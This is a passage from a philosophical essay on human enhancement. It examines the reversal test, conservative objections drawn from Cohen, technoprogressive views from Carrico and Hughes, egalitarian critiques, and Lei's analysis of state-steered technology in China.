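A peak somewhere within a wide range around the present level would be less of a coincidence. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is therefore less conclusive for very large changes, which are the ones that make Fukuyama's fears about equal rights most plausible.

The President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own position. *Beyond Therapy* suggested that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, then asked whether lifespans had already grown too long. The Council said it would not favour shortening the average lifespan and did not regard the present one as ideal, but it did not pursue the question further. Sandel can answer the test more easily, because he seems to think that parents already control their children too much and so can say that less control would be an improvement.

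Someone might object to an enhancement only because the rich would get it first. Bostrom and Ord reply by asking whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Few people would say so, although it would reduce inequality. But this reply works only when the people enhanced are already privileged. Raising or lowering the welfare of someone at the average makes society less equal, so that person's present level is the best as far as equality goes.

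### The chemical in the water

An opponent may answer that change itself is costly or dangerous, whichever direction it takes. Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to address such answers. They imagine a poison in the water supply that nobody can remove and that will cause mild brain damage in everyone. Scientists have a safe, affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would say that everyone should take it.

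Many years later the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so as people recover from the damage they will become cleverer than they have ever been. They could prevent this by adding more poison to the water, but almost nobody would recommend that. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is better to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also be better to raise it by the same amount in a world where nobody had poisoned the water, because the consequences would be the same.

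The story separates two things that people mean by the status quo, keeping intelligence at its usual level and doing nothing. When the poison arrives, people need the therapy to keep intelligence at that level. When the poison leaves, intelligence will rise unless they deliberately prevent it. Someone who favours taking the therapy and then doing nothing when the poison leaves has, in effect, approved of the rise, with whatever harms and risks it brings.

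The argument is weakest where it relies on people's refusal to add poison. They may refuse because they think it wrong to damage anyone's brain, rather than because they have compared the two levels of intelligence and judged the higher one better for society. Bostrom and Ord accept that the moral difference between acting and letting things happen may matter here, but hold that it doesn't change the consequences. They are right about that, but a reader's reaction to the story may still not be a judgment about consequences. Ten years after their paper, the philosopher Clarke remarked that no philosopher seemed to have applied the double reversal test in print.

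The simple test shifts the burden of proof to people who think that both more and less of a trait would be bad. If they can't explain why, others have grounds for suspecting bias. This does not show that raising the trait would be good, since a biased person may still be right. The test also concerns only the overall consequences of a change, so it does not address Habermas's complaint that parents wrong a child by choosing the child's genes. Bostrom and Ord go further and call the objections to enhancing intelligence extremely implausible, but that claim depends on the double test and on showing that their opponents' explanations fail.

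### Reasons for staying at the present level

One explanation is that evolution has already found the best balance. This is convincing for the ratio of heart size to body size, since natural selection would have removed a much worse one. Bostrom and Ord argue that it is convincing only when a trait plays the same part in life as it did for early humans, when its drawbacks have not changed, when evolution had time to find the best value, and when what helped people to have descendants also helps them to live well. Intelligence does not meet these conditions. A larger brain once used up scarce food and made childbirth more dangerous, but many people now have plenty to eat and can have a caesarean section. Abstract reasoning is also more useful in office work than it was on the savanna. A short essay, *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), suggests that the inclination to keep things as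 they are probably has some lasting adaptive value. Perhaps it does, but as with other evolved traits, we would have to ask whether it is still useful.

Transition costs can justify keeping an arrangement that is not the best available. The United States might be better off with metric units and still be wise not to switch. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument against a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller, because buildings and clothes are made for the present range of heights and nobody would gain much. They think the transition costs of raising intelligence would be small. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula, but they do that anyway, and these costs would arise only once, while the benefits would last.

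The height example is more awkward for them than they acknowledge. People have built their surroundings to suit their bodies, so present height is unsurprisingly close to the best for those surroundings. People have also built schools, laws and professions to suit present minds. This gives some reason to expect that raising or lowering intelligence would do harm at first, although the likely gains are much larger for intelligence than for height.

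The objection that enhancement has uncertain results is harder to dismiss. Bostrom and Ord answer that the results might also be better than anyone expects, and that leaving things alone would be better only if the expected loss were larger than the expected gain. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or medicine. Greater intelligence might also help people deal with pandemics and other threats, so refusing it carries risks.

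Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. He doubts their story about the *Australopithecus* tribe because the available evidence suggests that people in pre-industrial groups who lead uncomplicated lives are at least as happy as people in industrial societies. A cleverer *Australopithecus* would probably have lived longer, but there is no good reason to think it would have been happier. Clarke also says that opponents conflate the fear that a successful enhancement will have bad side effects with the fear that an attempt at enhancement will backfire. Bostrom and Ord assume a treatment that is safe and works, so their argument largely leaves out the second fear.

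Clarke is right that human history does not straightforwardly show the benefits of intelligence. But his evidence about happiness gives no special reason to prefer the present level of intelligence. If uncomplicated lives are just as happy, a modest fall in intelligence might do little harm, and few opponents of enhancement want to say that. They have a stronger argument in aversion to risk, which Clarke notes is close to the precautionary principle in environmental policy. A person may reasonably refuse a gamble that is favourable on average if the worst outcome is irreversible. This is a reason to go slowly with heritable changes, but a much weaker reason to oppose a drug that people can stop taking.

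### Conservative values and established wisdom

A conservative can also give a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any forecast. Since Edmund Burke wrote against the French Revolution in 1790, conservatives have held that traditions contain the experience of many generations and that societies cope badly with radical change. Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, call this experience "established wisdom". They defend enhancement but accept that it is prudent to ask whether the values it would promote are worth having. Someone who resists change for this reason is not biased, because they value the present for what it has preserved. Objecting even to gradual change, as Kass seems to, does suggest bias, since it implies that the present state is ideal.

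But established wisdom does not clearly favour the opponents of enhancement. Earlier generations admired intelligence and strength and tried to increase them. They also disagreed with one another, and individuals changed their minds. Roache and Savulescu mention Raymond Vande Wiele, who objected so strongly to IVF that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it. About ten years later, he became co-director of an IVF clinic.

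Roache and Savulescu ask whether bioconservatives object to the results of enhancement or to the means. To find out, they imagine a treatment that would strengthen everything bioconservatives value, including wisdom, humility and the appreciation of life as a gift. They call these qualities Factor X, a term they take from Fukuyama but use more loosely than he did. When Roache asked Sandel about a similar case in conversation, Sandel doubted that such a treatment was possible.

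A bioconservative could still refuse the treatment for fear that people would come to see one another as sets of abilities in need of an upgrade. Roache and Savulescu take this worry seriously because medicine already has a reputation for treating patients as objects, but they point out that only experience could show how far it would happen. A bioconservative might also object that a society can have too much humility, as it can have too much aggression. That is a reason to stop at the right amount, and Kass and Sandel plainly think that people now have too little humility. Roache and Savulescu conclude that neither worry justifies rejecting the treatment outright.

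Kass has a better answer, which they quote. He thinks that when a drug changes people without any effort or understanding of their own, they "cannot really own the transformations". A man made humble overnight by a pill would not have learned anything about his limits. This objection is about how a person acquires a quality, not how much of it there should be, so the reversal test doesn't apply. The objection isn't a bias, but it applies equally to a drug that cures depression, and few people would give up such a drug for that reason.

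### Cohen's defence of what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a preference for existing things and willingly called it a bias. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he argues for keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with a case in which Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use its unique material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should keep *David*, because someone who would make the exchange cares about the amount of beauty in the world but not about the statue itself.

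Cohen distinguished particular value, which a thing has because it is that very thing, from personal value, which it has because of its relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress for its personal value although she could buy a finer one. He thought that both kinds of value gave people a reason not to redesign human beings. He imagined a man replacing his defective flesh bit by bit with perfect artificial parts and called the scene "ghastly". He would even have kept some of humanity's bad features, such as envy, because they belong to the creatures that people cherish.

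Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this view to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones, even if the new children are just as good. Similarly, a person who opposes both higher and lower intelligence can say that either change would damage existing, valuable ways of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue from the reversal test, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss. Cohen thought the test did not apply to him, since Bostrom and Ord restrict it to judgments about consequences. Nebel answers that preserving valuable things may itself make the outcome better, so people the test targets can appeal to Cohen's principle.

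Cohen's conservative bias gives only a limited reason to resist enhancement. A woman who improves her memory still exists afterwards, whereas *David* would not if it were destroyed to make *Eve*. Pugh and colleagues compare her with All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's own examples. The college has installed plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still the same college, but a glass tower in the main quad would spoil it. They call acceptable changes "organic" and admit that the idea is hard to define. Cohen also held that justice always outweighs the conservative bias. Since he thought it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, and nobody chooses their genes, his principles seem to support some enhancement of the less gifted. Drugs that slowed ageing would even conserve abilities that people now lose.

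Other philosophers doubt that existence matters in itself. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that many of Cohen's examples involve things with historical significance, and anyone who wants to maximise value can count that significance as part of what makes them good. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to preserve existing things to psychology, because people become attached to things in their lives and breaking the attachment hurts. If Quigley is right, conservatism gives adults a reason to be careful about changing themselves or one another, but little reason to object to different genes in an embryo, to which nobody is yet attached.

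### A conservative case for enhancement

All these arguments compare enhancement with a world that otherwise stays the same. A 2016 paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* rejects that comparison and uses Cohen's principle to argue for enhancement. The paper assumes that people ought to keep their present values even if better ones are available. It argues that automation, artificial intelligence and robotics threaten those values, that biomedical enhancement could help protect them, and that conservatives should therefore prioritize developing it.

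The paper describes threats to work, democratic government and personal achievement. A surgeon who has spent years mastering a skill may lose her job to a robot that is more precise and never tires. Patients might do better, but she would lose much of what gives her life meaning. Drugs that steadied her hands and improved her concentration might let her keep up. In government, officials increasingly rely on algorithms that citizens cannot understand, and a public with better memory and reasoning could hold those officials to account more easily. In private life, people who leave tasks to software may lose the abilities they no longer use, and they achieve less that is their own.

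This argument has much the same structure as the story of the poisoned water, in which something outside people's control threatens to diminish them and an enhancement makes up for it. Anyone who would accept the gene therapy to stay at the usual level of intelligence should take the argument seriously. It is also a good reply to conservatives who assume that refusing enhancement will keep human life as it is.

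But nobody in the story can remove the poison, whereas governments and employers can restrict automation. The paper answers that this would be difficult because commercial incentives and existing laws favour the machines. Yet its remedy requires a hospital to invest in enhanced surgeons when robots might be cheaper or better. An authority with the power to insist on that could keep its human surgeons without drugging them. Enhancement would help only where the machines' advantage was small enough for enhanced humans to close.

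Timing makes this unlikely. The paper concedes that biomedical enhancement has modest effects and is developing more slowly than automation, but replies that the danger gives conservatives more reason to prioritize it. A greater danger strengthens the case for a remedy only if the remedy can arrive in time. Since 2016, artificial intelligence has advanced far faster than any drug or implant for healthy people. If workers had to take drugs to keep their jobs, they would also face the pressure that Sandel describes among athletes, and Cohen wanted to preserve human beings, including their flaws, as well as their work. A conservative could reasonably accept a mild drug that kept people in charge of their own affairs, but rebuilding people until they could compete with machines would sacrifice much of what Cohen wanted to keep.

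## The technoprogressive case for free choice, safety regulation and equal access

Technoprogressives want adults to be free to alter their own bodies and minds, and they want democratic governments to make the treatments safe and distribute them fairly. They start from the questions that remain if there is no good reason to forbid enhancement: who may sell it, who checks that it is safe and who pays for it.

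### Carrico's definitions

Carrico (2004), in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, objected to sorting people into "transhumanists" and "luddites", because someone who approves of genetic tests on embryos may have any opinion about automation or space elevators. He suggested two looser terms for tendencies that the same person might show on different issues. "Tech-progressivism" meant active support for technological development in general, and for genetic, prosthetic and cognitive modification of human beings in particular. Tech-progressives believe that technology can liberate people when "legitimate democratic and accountable authorities" regulate it so that everyone with a stake gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits. "Bioconservatism" meant hesitancy about technological development and strong opposition to modifying human beings, in the name of "the natural". Carrico added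 that reasonable people of both kinds oppose development that is unsafe, unfair or undemocratic.

He revised the definition in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, an essay on his blog Amor Mundi. He changed the word to "technoprogressivism" and limited his support for modification to practices people choose with informed consent and without duress. He also distinguished technoprogressives from enthusiasts for unregulated markets. In his view, these enthusiasts treat the market as natural, much as bioconservatives treat the body as natural, and both groups use the idea of nature to keep the public out of decisions.

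Carrico counts technical gains as true progress only if they bring a fairer distribution of costs, risks and benefits. He also considers more democracy, more education and less violence inadequate unless technical gains support them. He remarks that the means to end poverty and illiteracy have presumably existed since the eighteenth century, but that people have lacked the political will to use them. This is good evidence that technology alone does not suffice, but it counts against his claim that social reform does not suffice either, because it implies that reformers could have ended poverty long ago with the tools they had. That claim is stronger for problems such as incurable disease, or poor countries' need for energy that does not come from fossil fuels. Most people would also call a cancer drug that only the rich can afford progress of a kind, because it still saves lives. Carrico's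 stricter definition is best read as a demand about what should follow such technical gains.

### What counts as consent

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defined "morphological freedom" as the right to modify oneself according to one's desires, and derived it from people's ownership of their own bodies. In a post on Amor Mundi (2006), Carrico objects that this protects people only from interference. Suppose a woman signs up for a risky drug trial because she cannot otherwise pay for medical care. Carrico calls this sort of consent "vacuous", though a strict defender of contracts would accept it. He says "substantiated" consent requires trustworthy information, no force or fraud, and enough security to say no, which for him includes universal health care and a guaranteed income. He also gives people who refuse a treatment the same standing as people who want it, and complains that most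 advocates of morphological freedom lean towards intervention.

He is more concerned with how people choose than with what they choose. He writes on Amor Mundi that a trait is acceptable if a person who has it can still give consent that others recognise, which he calls "legible" consent. He deliberately sets this standard lower than "optimality", because officials who enforced an optimal body or mind would impose conformity. Deafness and mild autism both meet the legible consent standard. A deaf woman may refuse an implant that would let her hear, and a hearing man could in principle ask a doctor to make him deaf.

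The one limit Carrico (2007) sets in *Extremism in the Defense of Diversity Is No Vice* is that nobody may choose, for themselves or for a dependant, a change that would end the person's ability to consent at all. But he defends parents who screen embryos to have a deaf child, since deaf people can consent as well as anyone. His reason is partly personal. Doctors once treated homosexuality as an illness, and Carrico, who is queer, has no doubt that a rule requiring optimal traits would have forced him into therapy or kept him from being born.

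The comparison is a persuasive argument against forcing treatment on anybody. It is a weaker defence of choosing an embryo because, as Habermas objected, the child has not consented. Carrico's test would also allow parents to select for a painful illness that left the mind clear. He calls consent a rule of thumb that leaves many details of policy open, and regulators would need a further rule for embryo selection.

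### Hughes's rules for regulators and insurers

Hughes turned this outlook into a list of policies in 2009. He wants independent regulators to check that an enhancement is safe and effective, and to stay neutral about the life goals people use it for. He would not let them ban a technology for vaguely defined harm to the family or social solidarity, the sort Sandel predicts. He would judge drugs the same way, so low-risk drugs for concentration would be easier to get than methamphetamine. He also wants public funding for research into ageing, an end to patents on the human genome, and legal rights based on mental capacities instead of species.

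Hughes accepts that enhancement could make inequality worse, and his remedy is to provide it to everyone. He points out that progressives looked for ways to get expensive HIV drugs to all who needed them and never tried to ban them. He adds that a ban in one country penalises only the poor. When Italy restricted fertility treatment in 2004, women with enough money went to clinics elsewhere in Europe.

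Because no public insurer can pay for everything, Hughes would set priorities by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead of by whether a treatment is therapy or enhancement. QALYs are calculated by multiplying length of life by its quality, so a year in full health counts as 1 and a year at half quality counts as 0.5. The basic public plan would cover whatever yields the most QALYs per dollar, and people would pay for the rest themselves.

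Suppose that a drug to slow ageing costs $5,000 and gives a healthy person six extra months in full health, or 0.5 QALYs. A treatment for a chronic illness costs $20,000 and raises the quality of one year from 0.6 to 0.8, a gain of 0.2 QALYs. The drug therefore costs $10,000 per QALY, and the treatment costs $100,000. Under Hughes's rule, the insurer would fund the drug first, although it is an enhancement for healthy people.

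Many readers will feel that the 50 patients have a stronger claim because they are worse off. An insurer could give extra weight to severe illness, but that would depart from Hughes's rule. Using QALYs also brings back the idea of normal health, which he wants to discard. Health economists ordinarily put full health at the top of the scale, so a healthy woman whose memory improves scores 1 both before and after. Under the rule, a longer life therefore counts as a benefit but her better memory does not, unless people agree on how far above 1 the scale should go and how much a better memory should add to the score.

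The plan also leaves a gap in equal access. A highly effective but very expensive enhancement would yield few QALYs per dollar and fall outside basic coverage, so only the rich could buy it. Egalitarians worry most about such enhancements.

### When everyone takes the same drug

Some treatments help people only by putting them ahead of others. Suppose 100 equally able candidates sit an exam for ten jobs, each worth $100,000 more than the alternative. A $1,000 drug improves their exam scores but not their job performance. If only one candidate takes it, her chance of a job rises from 10 to 20 per cent. If everyone else takes it and she doesn't, her chance falls to 5 per cent. The table shows the value of her chance, minus the price of the drug if she takes it.

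| | Nobody else takes the drug | Everybody else takes it |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses it | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| She takes it | $19,000 | $9,000 |

She does better by taking the drug whatever the others do, and so does each of them. So they all take it, each one's chance of a job goes back to 10 per cent, and each is $1,000 poorer than if the drug had never existed.

Informed consent does not prevent this, because every candidate may understand the drug perfectly, choose it freely and have good reason to take it. Universal access does not help either. If the government hands out the drug, taxpayers spend $100,000 and candidates have the same chances as before. A regulator who checks safety and efficacy would approve the drug, because a trial that compared users with non-users would find that the users got more jobs. The trial would miss the lack of any overall benefit unless it also counted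 the non-users' losses.

Bill McKibben made the pressure on parents a main theme of *Enough*. According to a review by George Gessert, he predicts an "arms race" of all against all. The economist Lester Thurow had written that if parents could add 30 points to a child's IQ, the child whose parents declined would be "the stupidest child in the neighborhood". Campaigners against heritable enhancement quote him in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The New Technologies of Human Genetic Modification* (2002). David Gelernter's review of McKibben's book, excerpted by Seton Hill University (2003), describes a race between generations, in which parents buy a child 25 extra IQ points and an upgrade of 50 is on sale by the time that child has children. The child would be outclassed but would still think better than without the 25 points, so being outclassed matters only to the extent that intelligence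 is valuable because one has more of it than others.

Most enhancements are mixed in this respect. Extra height is worth little once everybody has it, while a strong immune system is just as useful when the neighbours have one too, and it also protects them. Intelligence helps people win places at good universities and also helps them find cures for diseases. A June 2009 statement by Hughes for the IEET gives priority in public funding to technologies with "general benefits", such as anti-ageing treatments. Under this policy, a government would not pay for the exam drug, but the candidates could still buy it.

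Carrico also warned of a "permanent arms race" in *The Freedom to Enhance* (Amor Mundi, 2014). He expected people who believe in optimal bodies to call an unenhanced person a burden on society and to propose laws that penalise staying unenhanced. In the exam example, a race can begin without any such law or belief. Carrico ties consent to a guaranteed income and health care, which would slow the race by making losing less painful. But candidates would still have a reason to take the drug unless the jobs were worth less than $10,000 more than the alternative.

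Otherwise somebody has to restrict or tax the drug. The examiners could forbid it, as sports federations forbid doping. Hughes's principles allow this, since he lets regulators protect "other tangible public goods" besides safety and efficacy, and a measurable loss to other candidates is tangible enough. But a technoprogressive who supports such measures accepts that a drug may need to be restricted or taxed even if it is safe, freely chosen and available to everyone.

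### Inequality and market eugenics

Left bioconservatives doubt that equal access will ever arrive. The most persistent of them is the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian campaign group. The law professor Hank Greely attributed its position to "the lure of naturalness". Marcy Darnovsky of the Center replied in Darnovsky and Greely's *All in the Genes* (2008) that the Center opposes heritable enhancement on grounds of social justice and equality. Darnovsky (2013) welcomes other uses of biotechnology, such as new drugs, better diagnosis and the DNA tests that free innocent prisoners.

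In its 2002 booklet the Center for Genetics and Society proposed permanent worldwide bans on cloning children and on heritable genetic changes, with regulation of everything else. It quoted a forecast by the molecular biologist Lee Silver, who imagined that a tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", would run the economy and the media while "Naturals" worked for low pay, until the two became separate species. The Center argued that banning heritable changes would sacrifice little medical benefit, because nearly all couples at risk of passing on a disease can avoid it by screening embryos. Its answer to Hughes's point about travel was that worldwide bans would leave the rich with nowhere to go for the procedures.

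In *Reproductive Genetic Technologies & Social Justice Implications*, Darnovsky (2021) does not expect a law to confine heritable editing to serious disease, because people disagree about what a disease is, American doctors may use an approved treatment for purposes the regulator never considered, and fertility clinics are businesses that need customers. Some companies already offer prospective parents scores that supposedly predict an embryo's traits. The founder of one, Orchid, defended its product by saying that "no one's forcing you to buy". Carrico rejects this thin idea of consent, which puts him closer to Darnovsky on this point than their labels suggest.

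Darnovsky also argues that an upgrade might entrench privilege even if it had no biological effect. Teachers and tutors who believed in the upgrade would treat the children of rich parents as special, and everyone would credit the genes for the results. A regulator that demanded proof of efficacy, as Hughes proposes, could keep a useless upgrade off the market. But once the regulator had approved an editing technique for some disease, doctors could offer it for other traits without further proof, so Hughes's safeguard would need a rule against such use.

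Hughes replies that critics who care only about safety and fair distribution should be satisfied with strong regulation and universal health care, and that any who are not must have a deeper disagreement with the Enlightenment. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) had gone further, arguing that technology could remove some causes of inequality and that public insurance could let all parents give their children abilities equal to those of other children. Hughes also thinks that rich early buyers would make enhancements cheaper and better for later users.

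This reply does not account for the order of events. When Hughes wrote, the United States had no universal health care, and he listed it among the goals progressives had yet to achieve. If enhancements come first, the rich will have them while others wait for public coverage. That may be tolerable for a drug, since a later government can give it to everyone. It is much harder to accept for changes to embryos, because no later subsidy can alter how poorer children born in the meantime began life. Carrico's definition makes support conditional on fair distribution, so a technoprogressive who takes it literally should oppose the sale of heritable enhancements until the public system is in place. This worry about equality is legitimate, and one can hold it without rejecting the Enlightenment.

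The case for a permanent ban is weaker. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Silver Spoons and Golden Genes* (2018) discusses a fear that routine embryo screening would leave genetic disease concentrated in particular groups, divided by culture, geography or poverty. Richer families would then have less reason to care about a cure. This inequality would come from preventing disease, and the Center for Genetics and Society would regulate the technique rather than ban it. If regulation and public funding are an adequate answer to unequal screening, it has to explain why they could never be adequate for enhancement. It can argue that enhancement could create a larger gap and that the changes pass to descendants. These are reasons for more caution, but they may not hold for every trait.

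Technoprogressives also warn that bans drive a technology underground. Hyink (2005), in *The Third Axis*, argues that prohibiting nanotechnology and self-improving artificial intelligence would create black markets that nobody can regulate. A fertility clinic is easier to police than software because it needs trained staff, equipment and paying patients. But by Darnovsky's own figure, some 70 countries prohibit heritable editing, which leaves many others where a clinic might open.

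### Bailey's case against majority rule

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, shares Hughes's enthusiasm for enhancement but thinks he is wrong to rely on democratic government to protect it. In *Trans-Human Expressway*, his Reason review of *Citizen Cyborg*, he accuses Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, the social democracies that Hughes praises, had already outlawed many of the techniques he wants people to have. In *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*, a 2009 paper published by Reason, Bailey adds that elected legislators in 30 American states passed laws for the forced sterilisation of "unfit" people, and that doctors had sterilised some 66,000 people by the 1960s. Elected legislators also wrote the laws against interracial marriage, which judges later struck down.

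His best recent example is the Whitaker family of Sheffield. Their son Charlie had a rare anaemia and needed a blood transfusion every three weeks. In 2002 his parents asked Britain's fertility regulator to let them choose an embryo whose tissue would match his. The regulator refused and called the procedure "unlawful and unethical". The Whitakers went to the United States, where their son James was born in June 2003. Doctors transplanted stem cells from his umbilical cord into Charlie, and six years later both boys were reportedly healthy.

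Hughes would have allowed the procedure too, because the regulator's objection was moral, not about safety. But the case shows a conflict between his wish for democratic authorities to govern technology and his wish for them to leave morality out of it. Where most voters favour a moral restriction, he has to give up one or the other. He could protect free choice with a constitutional right that no majority can override, which would concede much of what Bailey asks while keeping safety rules and public funding. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Transhumanist libertarian*, a reply to Bailey, criticises his "disturbing hostility to democracy" but grants that his general worry about majorities is valid.

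Bailey takes his principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens with different but reasonable views of life should not use state power to suppress one another's. *The Case for Enhancing People* (Bailey 2011) says that those who don't want enhancement should let others go ahead "without hindrance", and that fears of an "enhancement divide" are largely illusory. The principle protects what adults do to themselves, but it is less useful when their choices affect other people. In the exam example, the candidate who refuses the drug loses half her chance of a job because the others take it, so she has a reason to object that doesn't involve imposing her view of life on them.

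Hughes had already given libertarian transhumanists several reasons to want a capable state. He argued that private firms cannot be left to manage the worst risks, since no insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. He also argued that a frightened public will demand bans unless it trusts the safety rules. Finally, he argued that enhanced people will at first be a small minority, whom only a strong liberal state can protect from persecution. Bailey shares this fear of majorities, but he would take the question away from voters, while Hughes expects minorities to win protection by building coalitions, as civil rights movements have done. The history Bailey recounts suggests that minorities need both approaches, since courts struck down the old laws but legislatures had to pass new ones against discrimination.

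### Why Carrico gave up the word

Transhumanists adopted Carrico's term against his wishes. Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) quotes Hughes applying "technoprogressivism" to "left-of-center varieties of techno-optimism and transhumanism". Carrico says in Amor Mundi's *Do We Need "Technoprogressive" Politics?* (2012) that he stopped using the word when he realised transhumanists were using it to make their message respectable.

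His other, more general reason was that a label invites people to identify with it and then argue about being for or against "technology" instead of asking who bears the costs and risks of a particular development and who benefits. Carrico holds that commitments to democracy, sustainability and equality come first, and that there is no politics of technology separate from them. He thinks people on the left should understand science and pay attention to how technology develops, but don't need a movement or an identity to do so. Hughes treats attitudes to biotechnology as a separate political dimension, and he thinks the label has a practical use in forming alliances with libertarians on some issues and with left bioconservatives on others.

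Carrico is right that the label adds little to the programme, since universal health care, safety regulation and protection from fraud are ordinary social-democratic policies. But people who share those commitments can still disagree about enhancement. Darnovsky supports most of them, yet wants to ban enhancements that Hughes wants to subsidise. A label that marks this disagreement is useful, even if it is a poor name for a movement.

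Carrico kept the substance of his view after he dropped the name "technoprogressive". In comments on Amor Mundi in 2014, he compared enhancement with getting a tattoo, a graduate degree or an abortion. If more fanciful procedures ever became available, he wrote, governments should make sure that they were reasonably safe, that practitioners were competent and that nobody was deceived or under duress. He added that informed adults who still wanted the procedures should be free to have them, whatever he thought of their taste.

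## Technodevelopmental positions and the steering of technology

"Technodevelopmental" has no settled meaning. Carrico applies it to the whole politics of technological change, while Lei's similar word covers only state-led development. Bostrom and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, propose steering technologies by changing the order in which they arrive, though neither uses the word. These writers differ most over who steers technology. Carrico wants everyone affected to do so, while Lei describes a country where officials do. Bostrom and Buterin mainly address the people who fund, regulate and build technology.

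### Carrico on technodevelopmental struggle

Carrico (2013) argues in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* that technology exists only as particular tools and techniques, which people pay for, test, sell, regulate, repair and throw away. At any moment some lines of research are speeding up while others stall, so he thinks it makes no sense to say that technology itself is accelerating. He criticizes what he calls futurology, a way of talking that he finds in think tanks, in advertising and among transhumanists. In his account, futurologists describe a trend, treat it as a force that moves by itself, and conclude that people can only adapt to it.

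He treats progress in the same way. Progress is always towards some end, and people have different ends. Intensive coaching may improve a pupil's exam results but leave less room for independent thought, so whether it enhances the pupil depends on what one wants from a school. His best example is automation. Its promoters promised general prosperity and more leisure, but he says that without strong unions or progressive taxes it led to a generation of growing inequality. If he is right, people determined who gained from the machines through wage bargaining and tax law, and they could have done it differently. He calls such contests over what people build, how quickly, and who gains or loses "technodevelopmental struggle".

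Conservatives also take part in these contests. Carrico (2006), in *Technology Needs Democracy, Democracy Needs Technology*, distinguishes a corporate and a bioconservative form of conservative technodevelopmental politics. Corporate conservatives equate progress with the accumulation of useful inventions, which elites enjoy first and most. Bioconservatives, among whom he counts deep ecologists and opponents of abortion, seek bans on research. So a person can hold a technodevelopmental position without being progressive or even liking new technology. Kass's campaign against cloning is one example, and a drug company's campaign for longer patents would be another.

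Carrico calls the bans unenforceable, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If no technology has a path of its own, then laws, funding and public opinion can sometimes stop a technology, and saying that a ban must fail is the kind of prediction he criticises. Whether a particular ban would work depends on details such as who has the equipment and how easily inspectors can find it.

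In his 2013 essay, Carrico presents transhumanists and bioconservatives as mirror images. Transhumanists imagine an optimal human being and bioconservatives a natural one, but both would let a self-appointed elite decide what counts as optimal or natural, whatever informed and consenting adults want for themselves. He also thinks bioconservatives too readily believe transhumanist forecasts. C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), feared "Conditioners" who would remake humanity at will, and so credited them with a mastery that no scientist had. The comparison is fair to people who defend a fixed human nature, but less fair to Habermas, whose main concern is what parents may do to a child who cannot yet consent. Carrico accepts that people may oppose a technology on its merits without being bioconservatives.

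Carrico wants the people affected by new technology to have a say in it. Following Arendt, he thinks scientists must explain their work in ordinary language so that other citizens can judge what it is for. In *The Technodevelopmental Quartet*, Carrico (2007) names four trends that he expected to shape his lifetime: the depletion of resources such as oil and fresh water, cooperation over computer networks, longer and healthier lives, and the spread of weapons. He has preferred outcomes in each case, but he thinks nothing matters more than making the struggle over them democratic. This is a standard for judging procedures, and it gives little help to a government that must decide quickly or whose citizens disagree about who is affected. Patients and taxpayers, for example, might vote quite differently on public funding for life extension.

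### Lei's gilded cage

China shows what can happen when a government steers technology vigorously and the people affected have little say. Ya-Wen Lei's image for the Chinese system in *The Gilded Cage* (2023) comes from Chen Yun, who helped to build the planned economy in the early 1950s and later supported market reforms. According to George Hong Jiang's review of the book, Chen thought of the private economy as a bird that may fly only inside the cage of state control. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Ya-Wen Lei* (2024), Lei says her title refers both to China's success in creating the world's second-largest digital economy and to the growing body of rules and software with which the state and large technology companies control people.

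The policy grew out of a shortage of land in China's coastal provinces, where officials noticed in the mid-2000s that factories used a lot of land, water and electricity, while the property market offered more revenue. Some officials calculated the output per unit of land to decide what to put where. After the 2008 financial crisis hit China's export markets, Guangdong province pursued a strategy of "emptying the cage to change the birds", replacing labour-intensive firms with high-technology ones. Lyu (2025), reviewing Ya-Wen Lei's *The Gilded Cage*, describes how this provincial experiment became national strategy after Xi Jinping took power in 2012.

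Officials had to decide which firms to keep. Lei told Jay (2024), in *Ya-Wen Lei on her book “The Gilded Cage”*, that officials generally called an industry low-end if it relied on cheap labour, but never defined the term consistently. They tended to dislike small businesses and to favour ones that looked "cutting-edge and fancy". A favoured firm could get subsidies, bank credit, land and government contracts. Lyu reports that local authorities used fire safety, building and environmental rules to force out firms they considered outdated.

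Chinese officials also ranked workers. China's household registration system ties access to public schools and affordable housing to local status, and many local governments set standards for that status that favour educated people. Some migrant workers collected occupational certificates that were useless in their jobs, just to raise the scores that decide whether their children get a school place. *How China Bungled Techno-Development* (Lei, 2024) calls this a vicious cycle, because the children of people whom officials rank as low-end struggle to get the schooling that might have raised their own rank.

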